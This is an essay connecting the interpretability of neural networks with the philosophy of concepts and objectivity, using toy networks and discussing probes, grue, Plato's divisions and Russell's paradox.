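# Whether the concepts machines learn are objective or relative to the system that learns them

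## Concepts, learned representations and the senses of "objective"

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through successive layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, chooses the network's very many numerical settings, adjusting them until the outputs are right often enough on a set of examples. When researchers look inside a trained network, they find patterns of activity that occur with one kind of input, such as French text or pictures of dogs, and they often call these patterns concepts.

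Such concepts may be objective, in that the network has found divisions that already existed in the world and that any other good learner would find too. Or the divisions may come from the system's architecture, its task, the particular data it was trained on, or the tools people used to examine it. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, connects this question to an old dispute in the philosophy of science over whether scientists discover structures in nature or construct them. Culcu classified five machine-learning papers by which view each seems to assume, and counted three as assuming construction and none as assuming discovery in nature. With five papers and one person doing the coding, that count is very weak evidence about what the field assumes, and no evidence about which view is right. "Concept" and "objective" are also ambiguous, so evidence that settles the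 question on one reading can leave it open on another.

### Three meanings of "concept"

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, states inside a thinker that stand for things and combine into thoughts roughly as words combine into sentences. On this account, someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy has one internal symbol for Dave, one for Cathy and one for being taller. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), the view is attractive because it explains how people can have an unlimited number of thoughts with a finite stock of symbols. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects that people believe plenty of things they have never represented. For example, most people believe that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though hardly anyone has ever considered it. Similarly, it can make sense to say that a chess program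 thinks it should get its queen out early, even when nothing in the program represents that rule.

Other philosophers, many of them influenced by Wittgenstein, hold that a concept is an ability. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and to draw some inferences about them. Michael Dummett supports this view with a regress argument. If an inner symbol explains what a word means, something must explain what the inner symbol means, and a further symbol would need explaining in the same way. The usual reply is that something must explain how people tell cats from other things, and that the best explanation will include representations.

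On a third view, a concept is an abstract object, the content of a word, which many people can grasp and which belongs to none of them. The view is modelled on Gottlob Frege's "senses". "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name one man under two senses, which is why it can be news to someone that Orwell was Blair. Christopher Peacocke argues that concepts are not mental representations, since a mental representation has to be in someone's mind and there may be concepts that human beings will never acquire. The sun might destroy human life first, for instance. Defenders of the representational view reply that a type of representation can exist without any instances. They also object that abstract objects have no causes or effects, so it is unclear how a thinker could grasp one.

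These views can be combined, and for machines it matters which of them applies. Morgan and Wolfendale, in a conversation for the magazine *The Philosopher*, use the example of tigers. Engineers can train a computer system to label pictures of tigers accurately, and even to draw them, without the system understanding anything about tigers. A blind biologist may understand tigers very well but be unable to identify one by sight. Understanding includes knowing what follows from the label, such as that the animal is a mammal, a carnivore and a possible threat.

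The useful meaning of "concept" for comparing one network with another, or a network with a person, is a thin one. In this sense, a concept is whatever a thinker or system uses to group things as alike, and it is identified by what it applies to, not by how the system stores it. Logicians call the set of things a concept applies to its extent, and the properties that define it its intent. Otsuka (2024) gives this distinction a mathematical form in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*. Two systems with quite different internal structures can have the same concept in the thin sense, and neither needs to understand the things it groups.

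### From an input to a point in space

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list that a layer produces for one input is that input's activation vector. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane and a list of three marks a point in three-dimensional space, so researchers treat longer lists as points in a space of many dimensions. Otsuka describes word2vec, a simple program that learns from text. If the text contains 10,000 different words, each word goes in as a list of 10,000 numbers and comes out of the middle layer as a list of a few hundred. Words with similar meanings end up with vectors near each other, which usually means that the angle between them is small. The few hundred dimensions form in training, without a programmer choosing what they mean, and a single dimension usually has no particular meaning.

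A toy network shows the whole arrangement. Its input is three yes-or-no facts about an animal, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and its middle layer has two units, which compute

$$h_1 = 3\cdot\text{fur} + \text{wings}, \qquad h_2 = \text{fur} + \text{feathers} + 3\cdot\text{wings}.$$

| Animal | Fur | Feathers | Wings | Activation vector $(h_1, h_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | (3, 1) |
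| Bat | 1 | 0 | 1 | (4, 4) |
| Sparrow | 0 | 1 | 1 | (1, 4) |

The bat lies 3 units from the sparrow and about 3.2 from the cat, so by distance in this layer, the bat is slightly more like the sparrow than the cat. But a vertical line at $h_1 = 2$ separates the cat and the bat from the sparrow. A researcher who noticed this might call the horizontal direction a mammal feature. A feature here is a direction or pattern in activation space that someone takes to stand for one property.

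With thousands of inputs and hundreds of dimensions nobody can find such a line by eye, so researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes activation vectors as its input and tries to predict a property from them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining networks, gives the linear version as

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector, $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the probe learns, and $g$ turns the result into a label. The line through the toy example is a probe with $W = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2$, whose $g$ gives the label "mammal" to any positive result. The cat scores 1, the bat 2 and the sparrow −1.

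A probe that scores well shows that the property can be read off the activations. The survey warns that this doesn't show that the network uses the property. A probe can also score well simply because there are few examples. A horizontal line at $h_2 = 2$ separates the two flying animals from the cat, and the slanting line $h_1 + h_2 = 6$ separates the bat from the other two. Straight lines can divide three points in every possible way, unless the points lie in a row, so with these three animals a probe would "find" any property one cared to name. This becomes harder with more examples and easier with more dimensions.

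Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested how a network's width affects what a linear probe can recover from it. They generated data from two hidden numbers, scrambled the numbers through a fixed random formula, and fed the result to networks of different widths. Once a network had about 100 units in its middle layer, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained. Trained and untrained networks differed when the prediction ran the other way, from the hidden numbers to the activations. At a width of 1,024, the hidden numbers accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in the activations of a network trained under a penalty on large weights, but only about 20 per cent in an untrained one. On the same kind of test, six large vision models scored above the random baseline but well below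 the network trained on the generated data. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a property is one of the main things a network's activity varies with.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network lacks a concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a curved probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable straight ones, in several languages. But a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself and reveal little about the network.

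### Vehicle, content and property

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want researchers to stop using the word "feature" ambiguously. Sometimes it means something inside the model, such as a direction in activation space, and sometimes a property of the input, such as being a curve or showing the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the thing inside the model the vehicle of a representation, and what it stands for the content.

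The vehicle depends on the system. Suppose a second toy network has the same two units in the opposite order. The cat moves to (1, 3) and the sparrow to (4, 1), the bat stays at (4, 4), and the line that marks off the mammals now runs horizontally. The distances between animals and their groupings stay the same, and nothing about cats makes either order the right one. The difference in numbers between networks therefore shows only that vehicles are relative to the system, not that concepts are.

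The content of $h_1$ is harder to determine, because a high value could stand for being a mammal or for having fur. Both readings fit the cat, the bat and the sparrow, since the furry animals among them are also the mammals. They give different results for a dolphin, which is a mammal without a coat of fur. It has no feathers or wings either, so the network places it at (0, 0), on the sparrow's side of the line. This is a mistake if the content is *mammal*, but not if it is *furry*. Which reading is correct depends on what gives an inner state its content. The candidates that Williams and colleagues list include the state's relation to inputs, to the behaviour it drives, to the training examples and to the network's other representations. Philosophers have argued over this question for decades about human and animal minds, and it remains open for them as well as for networks.

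The property itself belongs to the animals, and a dolphin is still a mammal when a network classifies it as a bird. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction for human thinkers, between what a person's concept refers to and what the person applies it to. People who believe that arthritis can occur in muscles have a false belief about arthritis, but their concept still refers to arthritis. A property can therefore be fully objective even when it is doubtful whether a network represents that property or only a closely similar one.

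### Four senses of "objective"

"Objective" has at least as many meanings as "concept". Douglas (2004) distinguishes eight senses of the term as applied to science, and Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, uses three, one about the world, one about truth and one about method. Many of these senses concern how scientists should conduct themselves. Four senses matter most for concepts, and the following sections test each in turn.

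In the plainest sense, something is objective if it exists without minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many philosophers use "objective reality" for whatever exists as it is, independently of anyone's awareness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* gives the example of a room that feels hot to one person and cold to another, though its temperature is the same for both. A grouping is relative to thinkers and their attitudes, and so not objective in this sense, if it would no longer hold without minds or learning systems, or if they all viewed it differently.

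In a second sense of "objective", the world, not the learner, determines which concepts the learner acquires. A grouping could pass the earlier test and still fail this one if the learner picked it up only because of its own make-up. In this sense, concepts can be relative to the architecture (how the designers wired the network), the training objective (the task on which they scored it) or the data. These need not matter equally. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compares how similar pairs of vision models are on one set of images with how similar they are on others. The training objective was central to whether the similarity carried over, while architecture and size appeared to matter less. This finding concerns the stability of similarities between models, which can include shared errors.

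The method used to inspect a network can also introduce features that seem to belong to the network. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model with the same data, changing only the autoencoders' random starting values. In one case, with a dictionary of about 131,000 entries, only 30 per cent of the features were common to the different runs. Since the language model had not changed, the variation came from the method of inspection.

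Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features which recur from run to run carry most of the information that matters for the model's predictions. The other features don't recur individually, but they fall within regions of activation space that do. Much of the disagreement between runs may therefore be like that between two surveyors who map the same field with their axes at different angles, so it doesn't establish that the features are inventions.

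A concept is objective in a third sense if independent learners share it. In this sense, a concept could instead be relative to the random settings from which training begins, because two otherwise identical runs can produce different networks. Experiments are needed to determine how far real networks converge. Independence matters here, since two networks that learned from the same text may agree because of a quirk in that text.

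In the most demanding sense, a concept is objective if it is privileged whatever one's purposes. The usual example is "grue", a made-up word for green things first observed before a certain date and blue things first observed afterwards. Everybody agrees that it is better to theorise about green things than about grue things. In *Mind-Independence, Realism, and Reality*, Thompson (2025) presents the dispute as being over whether green is better objectively or better for creatures like us. Theodore Sider holds that the world comes with its own divisions and that good concepts follow them. Thompson suggests that these divisions may depend partly on our interests and ways of thinking, so that some really are better than others without being better for every possible inquirer.

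Sider finds it incredible that the world's joints, its own divisions, should depend on us, though he admits he has little argument for this. Thompson objects that when a theory of these divisions is simple and explains a lot, nobody can tell whether that is because it is true or because such theories suit human minds. Page similarly argues in *Carving Nature at its Inherent Joints* that we can't compare a classification with reality's own divisions without assuming in advance what those divisions are. These objections make it hard to say what would count as finding a privileged division, but they don't show that there are none. The obvious place to look is natural kinds, which are groups whose members share properties for a reason.

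When "objective" means privileged, the contrasting view is that the best way to divide something up depends on one's interests. This issue arises for the insides of networks as well as for the world outside them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They expect the best division to depend on whether the researcher wants to control the outputs, understand how the network handles new cases, or detect deception.

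Money passes some of these tests and fails another. Two networks trained separately on the accounts of two countries might both group coins, notes and bank balances together, so independent learners could share the concept. The world, including what people do, would determine what belongs in the group, and a network that added bus tickets would be wrong. Yet without people there would be no money. Wolfendale adds that things can depend on minds in more than one way. A five-pound note is worth five pounds because people take it to be worth that. A business cycle also needs people, but its course doesn't follow what they believe about it, and all of them can be wrong about when the next recession will come.

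## Whether concepts exist independently of minds

A concept would be objective in the plainest sense if it existed whether or not anyone thought with it. Platonists believe that some things exist in this way, outside space and time and without causes or effects. They usually include numbers and properties, and some also include the contents of thoughts. Their main opponents are conceptualists, who believe such things exist only in the mind, and nominalists, who deny that they exist at all.

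### The one over many

All beds have something in common. It can't be any one bed, because that bed could burn and the others would still be beds. In his "one over many" argument, Plato concludes that they all share a single further thing, the Form of the bed. According to course notes from the Wabash Center, a passage of his *Republic* means that every set of things with a common name has its own Form, so the many beds and tables have just two Forms between them.

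On this reading, every general term that anyone coins has a matching Form. In *One over many*, Fine (2016) denies that Plato believed this. On her account, Plato agrees with Aristotle that we can't learn from language which properties the world contains, and he mostly uses other arguments for Forms that exist apart from things. She credits the philosopher David Armstrong with distinguishing the version of the argument that relies on the meanings of words from the version that doesn't. The second version has to start from the likeness between the beds themselves, so it could apply to a network that groups photographs but has no words for them.

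Nominalists reply that we can explain how things are alike without positing a further thing that they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Platonism in Metaphysics* attribute this answer to philosophers like Michael Devitt. On this view, explaining why one thing is furry and why another is furry already explains how the two are alike. Cats and bats are both furry because of the hair on their skin, and a third item called furriness adds nothing to the explanation. Conceptualists can agree that cats and bats were alike before anyone noticed, and say that thinkers created the single category "furry" when they grouped them.

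These replies weaken the argument a good deal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Platonism in Metaphysics*, many philosophers think a stronger argument starts from truths that seem to mention abstract objects. If there are infinitely many prime numbers, then prime numbers apparently exist, and if cats and bats have several properties in common, then so do properties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Nominalism* explains that nominalists about mathematics argue either that mathematical claims can be true without mathematical objects existing or that the claims are false.

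Plato raised some of the best-known difficulties for Forms. In his *Parmenides*, according to an outline from Boise State University, a Form must be present in its instances either whole or in parts. If it is whole in each, it is separate from itself, and if it is in parts, then a part of smallness is smaller than smallness. Another argument, the Third Man, begins with several large things and the Form of largeness that they share. If largeness is itself large, then it and the other large things need another Form to explain what they share, and so on without end. Modern platonists can avoid both arguments because they don't think of a property as a stuff that things contain, or of largeness as a large thing.

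### Frege's shared thoughts

The German logician Gottlob Frege reached a similar position by thinking about disagreement. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege (1918) uses "thought" for what a sentence expresses, which can be true or false, and argues that a thought is not an idea in somebody's mind. An idea, in his sense, belongs to one person, as a pain does. Two people can look at the same strawberry, but neither can have the other's impression of it. If Pythagoras's theorem were an idea, each person would have a separate theorem, and one could be true and another false without conflict. Frege compares this to two people arguing over whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket.

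Frege infers that thoughts are not ideas, which each belong to a single mind, because people can contradict each other and many of them can work on one science. Thoughts aren't physical things either, since nobody can perceive them with the senses, so he assigns them to a "third realm". A theorem is true before anyone discovers it, and an astronomer can apply it to events that happened when nobody on earth knew it. Frege's argument concerns whole thoughts, but two people who share the thought that bats are mammals presumably also share its parts, including the concept of a mammal.

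The argument gives good reason to think that contents are not private, but weaker reason to think that they would exist without minds. Two patients can have the same illness, and their doctors can disagree about it, though the illness doesn't exist apart from patients. A conceptualist can say that two people share a thought when they are in mental states of the same type, and contradict each other when one accepts what the other rejects. Platonists will answer that a type of state, unlike the states themselves, is already abstract. They still need a reason to think that the type exists when nobody is in such a state, since the fact that people share thoughts doesn't provide one.

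Frege's premise that impressions are private also fails for machines. An engineer can copy a network's activation vectors and compare them with another network's, which nobody can do with people's impressions of a strawberry. But the two toy networks with their units in opposite orders shared a concept even though their vectors differed. They share what the concept applies to, and the dispute over whether that exists by itself is the same for networks as for people.

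### Knowing about things that have no effects

Even if concepts exist as abstract objects, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them, or grasp one concept and not another. People know about trees because light from trees reaches their eyes, but nothing travels from an abstract object to a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most important argument against platonism.

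Frege anticipated the objection and replied that even perception needs more than the senses supply. Two people looking at a tree have different retinal images and different impressions, yet they see the same tree in the same place. Something other than sense impressions must take them from their impressions to the tree, and Frege suggests that something similar could let people grasp a thought without any impressions. He held that reason alone is enough to know the foundations of arithmetic. In *Frege on Knowing the Third Realm*, Burge finds it puzzling that Frege says so little about how people know these foundations, when his main project was to explain arithmetical knowledge.

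The comparison with perception doesn't remove the difficulty. People's impressions of the tree are a guide to where it is because they would change if someone moved it. Frege accepts that thoughts and the world don't act on each other in this way, and that thoughts affect anything only through the people who grasp them. So if someone grasps the wrong thought, the right one has no effect on them that could correct the mistake.

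Mark Balaguer, who wrote the Stanford entry on platonism, has developed a different reply, which he calls plenitudinous or full-blooded platonism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Platonism* discusses it under the second name. On this view, every abstract object that could exist does exist, so nobody needs contact with these objects to describe them correctly. Someone who dials a made-up telephone number will often reach nobody, but if every possible number had a subscriber, any number of the right length would work, and the caller wouldn't need to know anything about the subscribers. Similarly, any consistent description of an abstract object fits one, and people can check a description for contradictions by reasoning alone.

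Critics ask how anyone could know that there are so many abstract objects. Balaguer answers that the objection was about how people could have reliable beliefs if platonism were true, so an explanation may assume that these objects exist, just as an account of eyesight may assume that there are trees. He doesn't claim to have proved that they exist, and he thinks a form of nominalism is just as defensible. The reply has a drawback when applied to concepts, because if every consistent concept exists, a concept's existence is no reason to prefer it to any other consistent concept.

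### A property for every set

The abundant view of properties also implies, in a few steps, that any network's concepts exist independently of minds. According to this view, for every set of things, there is a property that all and only its members have. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025) explain in *Conceptual spaces* that the American philosopher David Lewis held this view.

We can count the unit $h_1$ in the toy network as active when its value is above 2. The network's arithmetic is fixed, so each possible input either activates the unit or doesn't. The inputs that activate it form a set, in this case the four of the eight possible inputs that have fur. On the abundant view, a property corresponds to this set. The set would have had the same members if nobody had built the network, since they can be listed without mentioning a network. So the property that the unit picks out existed before training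 and would have existed without it.

These steps work equally well for a unit in an untrained network or for a list of inputs chosen by tossing coins. The toy network's eight inputs form 256 sets. A picture of nine squares, each black or white, has 512 possible versions, which form $2^{512}$ sets, or about $10^{154}$. Nearly all the corresponding properties are gerrymandered, meaning that they lump together things with nothing relevant in common, as "cat or electron" does.

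Rejecting platonism doesn't help separate good concepts from gerrymandered ones. If there are no abstract objects, then neither the property of being a mammal nor the property of being on a list chosen by coin tosses exists as an object. If concepts exist only in minds, a gerrymandered concept exists as soon as someone thinks of it.

### Grue

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that evidence can support gerrymandered concepts as well as it supports ordinary ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* presents his example using 2050 as the dividing date. Something is grue if people first observe it before 2050 and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue, so a grue thing needn't ever change colour.

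Suppose geologists examined a thousand emeralds before 2050 and found them all green. All thousand were then also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for an emerald dug up in 2051, green on the first claim and blue on the second. Examining another thousand before 2050 wouldn't help, because each green stone would support both claims. On the simple view that every case that fits a generalisation supports it, the geologists have as much evidence for blue emeralds in 2051 as for green ones.

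Simplicity of definition can't be what makes "green" better than "grue", because which word counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with. In English, "green" is simple and the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman introduces a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if first observed before 2050 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as "grue if first observed before 2050, and otherwise bleen", so for this speaker the definition of "green" mentions a date.

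Goodman's own solution is that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make successful predictions. On this account, the preference for green over grue comes from the history of a language. The philosopher W. V. Quine traces it to the history of a species. He says that people are born with standards of similarity, and that natural selection has favoured standards that lead to successful predictions. Only essentialists make the preference fully independent of the creatures who have it, because they say that concepts suited to prediction match real groupings in nature, whose members share an essence.

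A network that learns from photographs taken before 2050 is in the same position as the geologists. Every green object in its training set is also grue, so the photographs alone can't have taught it "green" rather than "grue". If it still treats green things alike in 2051, that is partly because of how its designers built and trained it.

### The ugly duckling theorem

A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s makes it hard to argue, by counting shared properties, that green things are more alike than grue things. For example, the cat, the bat and the sparrow form eight sets, counting the empty one, so there are eight predicates that differ in which of the animals they apply to.

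| Predicate | Cat | Bat | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furry and feathered | no | no | no |
| Furry and wingless | yes | no | no |
| Furry and winged | no | yes | no |
| Feathered | no | no | yes |
| Furry | yes | yes | no |
| Winged | no | yes | yes |
| Wingless or feathered | yes | no | yes |
| Animal | yes | yes | yes |

Any two of the cat, the bat and the sparrow share two predicates. The cat and the bat share "furry" and "animal", the bat and the sparrow share "winged" and "animal", and the cat and the sparrow share "wingless or feathered" and "animal". In general, with $n$ objects, a predicate that applies to a given pair may or may not apply to each of the other $n-2$, so every pair shares exactly $2^{n-2}$ predicates. By this count, an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other, which is how the theorem got its name.

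As with "bleen", whether "wingless or feathered" looks contrived depends on the language, so looking contrived is not a good reason to strike it off the list. Suppose a language has a simple word for "furry" and another, "winthered", that means "wingless or feathered", but no word for "winged". Its speakers could still describe the winged animals among these three as those that aren't both furry and winthered, and to them "winged" would look like the contrived predicate.

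To say that some pairs are more alike than others, one must give some predicates more weight. A simple measure of similarity is

$$s(x,y)=\sum_P w(P)\,P(x)\,P(y),$$

where $P(x)$ is 1 if the predicate $P$ applies to $x$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w(P)$ is the weight of that predicate. If every weight is 1, each pair scores 2. If "furry" has a weight of 3, "winged" and "animal" have a weight of 1 each, and the rest have none, then the cat and the bat score 4, the bat and the sparrow 2, and the cat and the sparrow 1. With the weights of "furry" and "winged" the other way round, the bat is more like the sparrow.

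Distances between activation vectors also depend on the weights. In the toy network, the bat was slightly nearer to the sparrow than to the cat. If the weight on fur in $h_1$ goes up from 3 to 4, the bat moves to (5, 4) and the cat to (4, 1), while the sparrow stays at (1, 4). The bat is now 4 units from the sparrow and about 3.2 from the cat, so the cat is its nearest neighbour. In a real network, training sets the weights and so determines which things the network treats as alike.

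### Natural properties and sparse universals

Lewis and Armstrong both thought that some properties have a special status that doesn't depend on any system's weights. Philosophers call this a sparse view because only a few properties have that status.

Lewis kept his abundance of sets but singled out a select few as the perfectly natural properties. He expected physics to supply the examples, such as mass and charge. Other properties are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Among other uses, the perfectly natural properties let him define duplicates as things that share all of those properties. If every property counted, no two things would be duplicates, because each belongs to some set that leaves out the other.

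Lewis also used natural properties to explain what a law of nature is. He took the laws to be the axioms of whichever description of the world best combines simplicity with information. Scholz and Vosgerau note that this account fails if the description can use any predicate, because all of science can then be reduced to one law. Someone could invent a predicate $F$ that applies to things only in a world where all of physics is true. "Everything is $F$" would then be a very short law from which all of physics follows. Lewis answered that $F$ does not name a natural property and so cannot appear in a law.

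Armstrong placed the restriction on which properties exist. He believed in universals, properties literally present in each of the things that have them, but not in one for every predicate. He thought science has to find out which universals exist, and he allowed none for either-or predicates like "wingless or feathered". Finding out which universals exist is much the same task as finding out which of Lewis's properties are natural.

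A standard objection, in line with Thompson's doubts about the world's joints, is that the weighting comes from us. The Swedish cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors accepts something close to this. He represents concepts as regions in a space where distance represents how different things seem. He requires a natural concept's region to be convex, meaning that anything between two of its members also belongs to it. Green meets this requirement, but grue doesn't because its region splits in two at the chosen date. Gärdenfors recognised the worry that people could choose a space in which their favourite properties counted as natural.

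Scholz and Vosgerau object that this describes how minds economise, and that orcs and wizards would probably count as natural kinds by the same test. They also doubt that evolution ensures that economical concepts match the world, since poor reasoning can help a creature survive. Even green may depend partly on the observer, and they cite the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who argued that colour concepts pick out complex properties that depend on how people perceive surfaces. But they also point out that physics has moved far from everyday perception, which suggests that evidence can correct the weights people start with.

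People do supply the candidate concepts and the standards for comparing them, as the objection says, but that doesn't make every weighting equally good. Someone who had used a version of "grue" with 2020 as its dividing date would have expected the emeralds found since then to be blue, and they were green. Experience can rule out particular bad weightings in this way, but it never leaves exactly one, because there are endless versions with later dates that have not yet failed. The dispute that matters for machines is about which concepts are privileged and how far the world decides this, because even a list of things chosen by tossing coins could be said to be a concept that exists.

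## Plato's distinction between coherent and incoherent concepts

If a list chosen by tossing coins can count as an existing concept, existence alone can't separate good concepts from bad ones. A reader can reconstruct a distinction between coherent and incoherent concepts from four of Plato's dialogues, though he never draws it himself. The dialogues suggest two requirements stricter than existence. A concept is coherent if it is both consistent, meaning that something could fall under it, and unified, meaning that its members share more than membership.

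### Names without a Form

In Plato's *Phaedrus* (Fowler's translation, 1914), Socrates recommends gathering scattered things into a single kind and dividing a kind "where the natural joints are", without breaking any part as a bad carver would. His example is a pair of earlier speeches that seem to contradict each other, one condemning love and the other praising it. Socrates explains that both speeches start from madness but follow different branches of it, and reach two different things called "love".

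An animal has joints whether or not anyone carves it, so the comparison implies that kinds exist before anyone divides them. It doesn't help much with recognising a joint, but Plato's *Statesman* (Fowler's translation, 1925) helps more by describing some bad cuts. In the dialogue, a visitor from the city of Elea, whom translators call the Stranger, is trying to define statesmanship with a young man who shares Socrates' name. When they reach the care of herds, Young Socrates proposes separating the care of human beings from the care of beasts.

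The Stranger objects that his partner has removed one part and assumed the remainder was a single class because it had a single name. He says most Greeks make the same mistake when they call everyone else "barbarian", since the other peoples are countless and have no blood or language in common. He compares the mistake to dividing the numbers into 10,000 and all the rest, then inventing a name for the rest. He would rather divide them into odd and even.

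Arithmetic supports Plato's distinction. The product of two even numbers is always even, and the product of two odd numbers is always odd. But 50 and 200 both belong to the class "every number except 10,000", and their product is 10,000, which does not. The numbers in that class have nothing in common that 10,000 lacks, except that they are not 10,000.

The Stranger's rule is that a class is always a part of something larger, but "there is no necessity that a part be also a class". In *Tackling conventions*, Delle Donne (2021) takes this to mean that each part a division produces should match a Form. "Barbarian" would then be a name without a Form. This reading conflicts with the passage of the *Republic* that seems to assign a Form to every set of things with a common name, and it fits better with Fine's view that Plato didn't infer from language which Forms exist.

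Plato also considers whether some things are too lowly to have Forms. In his *Parmenides* (Fowler's translation, 1926), a young Socrates is sure that there are Forms of justice, beauty and goodness. He is undecided about man, fire and water, and he thinks it absurd that there should be Forms of hair, mud or dirt, though he worries that what is true of one thing may be true of all. Parmenides tells him that he is young and still cares too much about people's opinions. Parmenides later says that only a very gifted person will understand that everything has a class and an essence. The Stranger likewise says that his method gives noble things no more weight than ignoble ones. So a concept's dignity has no bearing on its unity, although mud might lack unity for another reason, such as being a mixture in no fixed proportions.

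### Which Forms combine

The requirement of consistency comes from Plato's *Sophist* (Fowler's translation, 1921), where the Stranger asks whether Forms can combine. If none could, motion and rest would have no share in being, so neither would exist. Nobody could state the view either, because calling things "apart" or "by themselves" already combines them with something. If all Forms could combine, motion itself would be at rest. The Stranger concludes that some combine and others don't, like the letters of the alphabet. Being is like a vowel, since it combines with both motion and rest, which can't combine with each other. We need grammar to know which letters combine, and he thinks we need a science, which he calls dialectic, to know which Forms do.

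Plato comes close to saying that a concept which joins two incompatible Forms applies to nothing, but he doesn't quite say so. He asks whether motion itself could be at rest, whereas the modern requirement is that a single thing could satisfy both descriptions.

The *Sophist* also complicates the case against "barbarian". Many scholars object to the word because it is negative, since barbarians share only the fact of not being Greek. Proios points out in *Division and Proto-Racialism in the Statesman* that the Stranger accepts negative kinds in the *Sophist*, such as the not-large. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Method and Metaphysics in Plato's Sophist and Statesman* (2005), "not large" there means having some other size, not merely being different from largeness. By the same reasoning, "not Greek" could mean belonging to some other people. According to the same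 entry, the Stranger never explicitly calls these negative kinds Forms.

The entry also casts doubt on whether the Stranger's lecture on parts and classes gives Plato's own view. The Stranger advises dividing things roughly in half, but following his own advice leads him to a comical result. He separates land animals from water animals, walkers from fliers, and hornless animals from horned ones. At the last step only pigs and people remain, so the statesman has more in common with the swineherd than the swineherd has with the shepherd. In the entry's translation, the Stranger even warns his partner never to think he has been given a clear explanation of the difference between a class and a part.

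In Fowler's translation of the warning, the Stranger denies only having said that classes and parts are entirely separate. He then asks Young Socrates to remember, as his real doctrine, the rule that a part need not be a class. The comedy is also stronger evidence against cutting in half than against that rule, because the Stranger recommends halving only as the safer way to find classes. It seems reasonable to keep the rule and drop the halving. But the requirement of unity then follows the *Statesman* more closely than the *Sophist*, and a reader who gives more weight to the not-large in the *Sophist* might separate coherent from incoherent concepts differently.

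### Four concepts

The two requirements give different results for "triangle", "round square", "barbarian" and "grue".

| Concept | Could anything fall under it? | Do its members share more than membership? |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Yes | Yes. On a flat surface, the angles of every triangle add up to 180° |
| Round square | No | It has no members to compare |
| Barbarian | Yes. Lydians and Phrygians did | No. They had no common descent or language |
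| Grue | Yes. A green emerald found today does | No. Some members are green and others blue, depending on when people first observe them |

No figure can be both round and square. Every point on the edge of a round figure is equally far from the centre, but in a square with sides of length 2, the middle of each side is 1 unit from the centre and each corner is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, units away. Asking whether round squares are unified is pointless, since there are none and any claim about all of them is trivially true.

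Unity, unlike consistency, comes in degrees and is harder to judge. Lydians and Phrygians shared some predicates, including "human and not Greek", and by Watanabe's theorem they shared as many as any other pair. Requiring unity therefore depends on a sparse view of properties, and anyone who rejects that view will say that "barbarian" looks disunited only to people who care about descent and language.

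### Contradictions that are hard to see

Anyone can see the contradiction in "round square" with a little geometry. Other concepts look harmless and contain a contradiction that even an expert can miss. In his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), Frege tried to derive arithmetic from logic. He assumed that every concept has an extension, the collection of things it applies to, and that this extension is itself an object. Two concepts have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same things:

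$$\{x : F(x)\} = \{x : G(x)\} \iff \forall x\,\big(F(x) \leftrightarrow G(x)\big).$$

Since extensions are objects, concepts can apply to them too. The extension of "cat" is not a cat, so it doesn't belong to itself. The extension of "extension" is an extension, so it does. "Does not belong to itself" therefore looks like an ordinary concept, which applies to some things and not to others. By Frege's assumption it has an extension, which we can call $r$, and a thing belongs to $r$ exactly when it doesn't belong to itself:

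$$\forall x\,(x \in r \leftrightarrow x \notin x).$$

This is supposed to hold for every object, and $r$ is an object, so we can put $r$ in place of $x$:

$$r \in r \leftrightarrow r \notin r.$$

If $r$ belongs to itself, it doesn't meet the condition for belonging to $r$, so it doesn't belong to itself. If it doesn't belong to itself, it meets the condition, so it does belong to itself. Bertrand Russell sent Frege this argument in 1902, when the second volume of the work was already at the printer.

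The concept "does not belong to itself" is consistent, because some things fall under it. The collection of all cats, for example, is not a cat, so it does not belong to itself. The concept "collection of exactly those things that don't belong to themselves" is inconsistent. Nothing could satisfy it, just as nothing could be a round square, but Frege had spent years on a system that implied something did.

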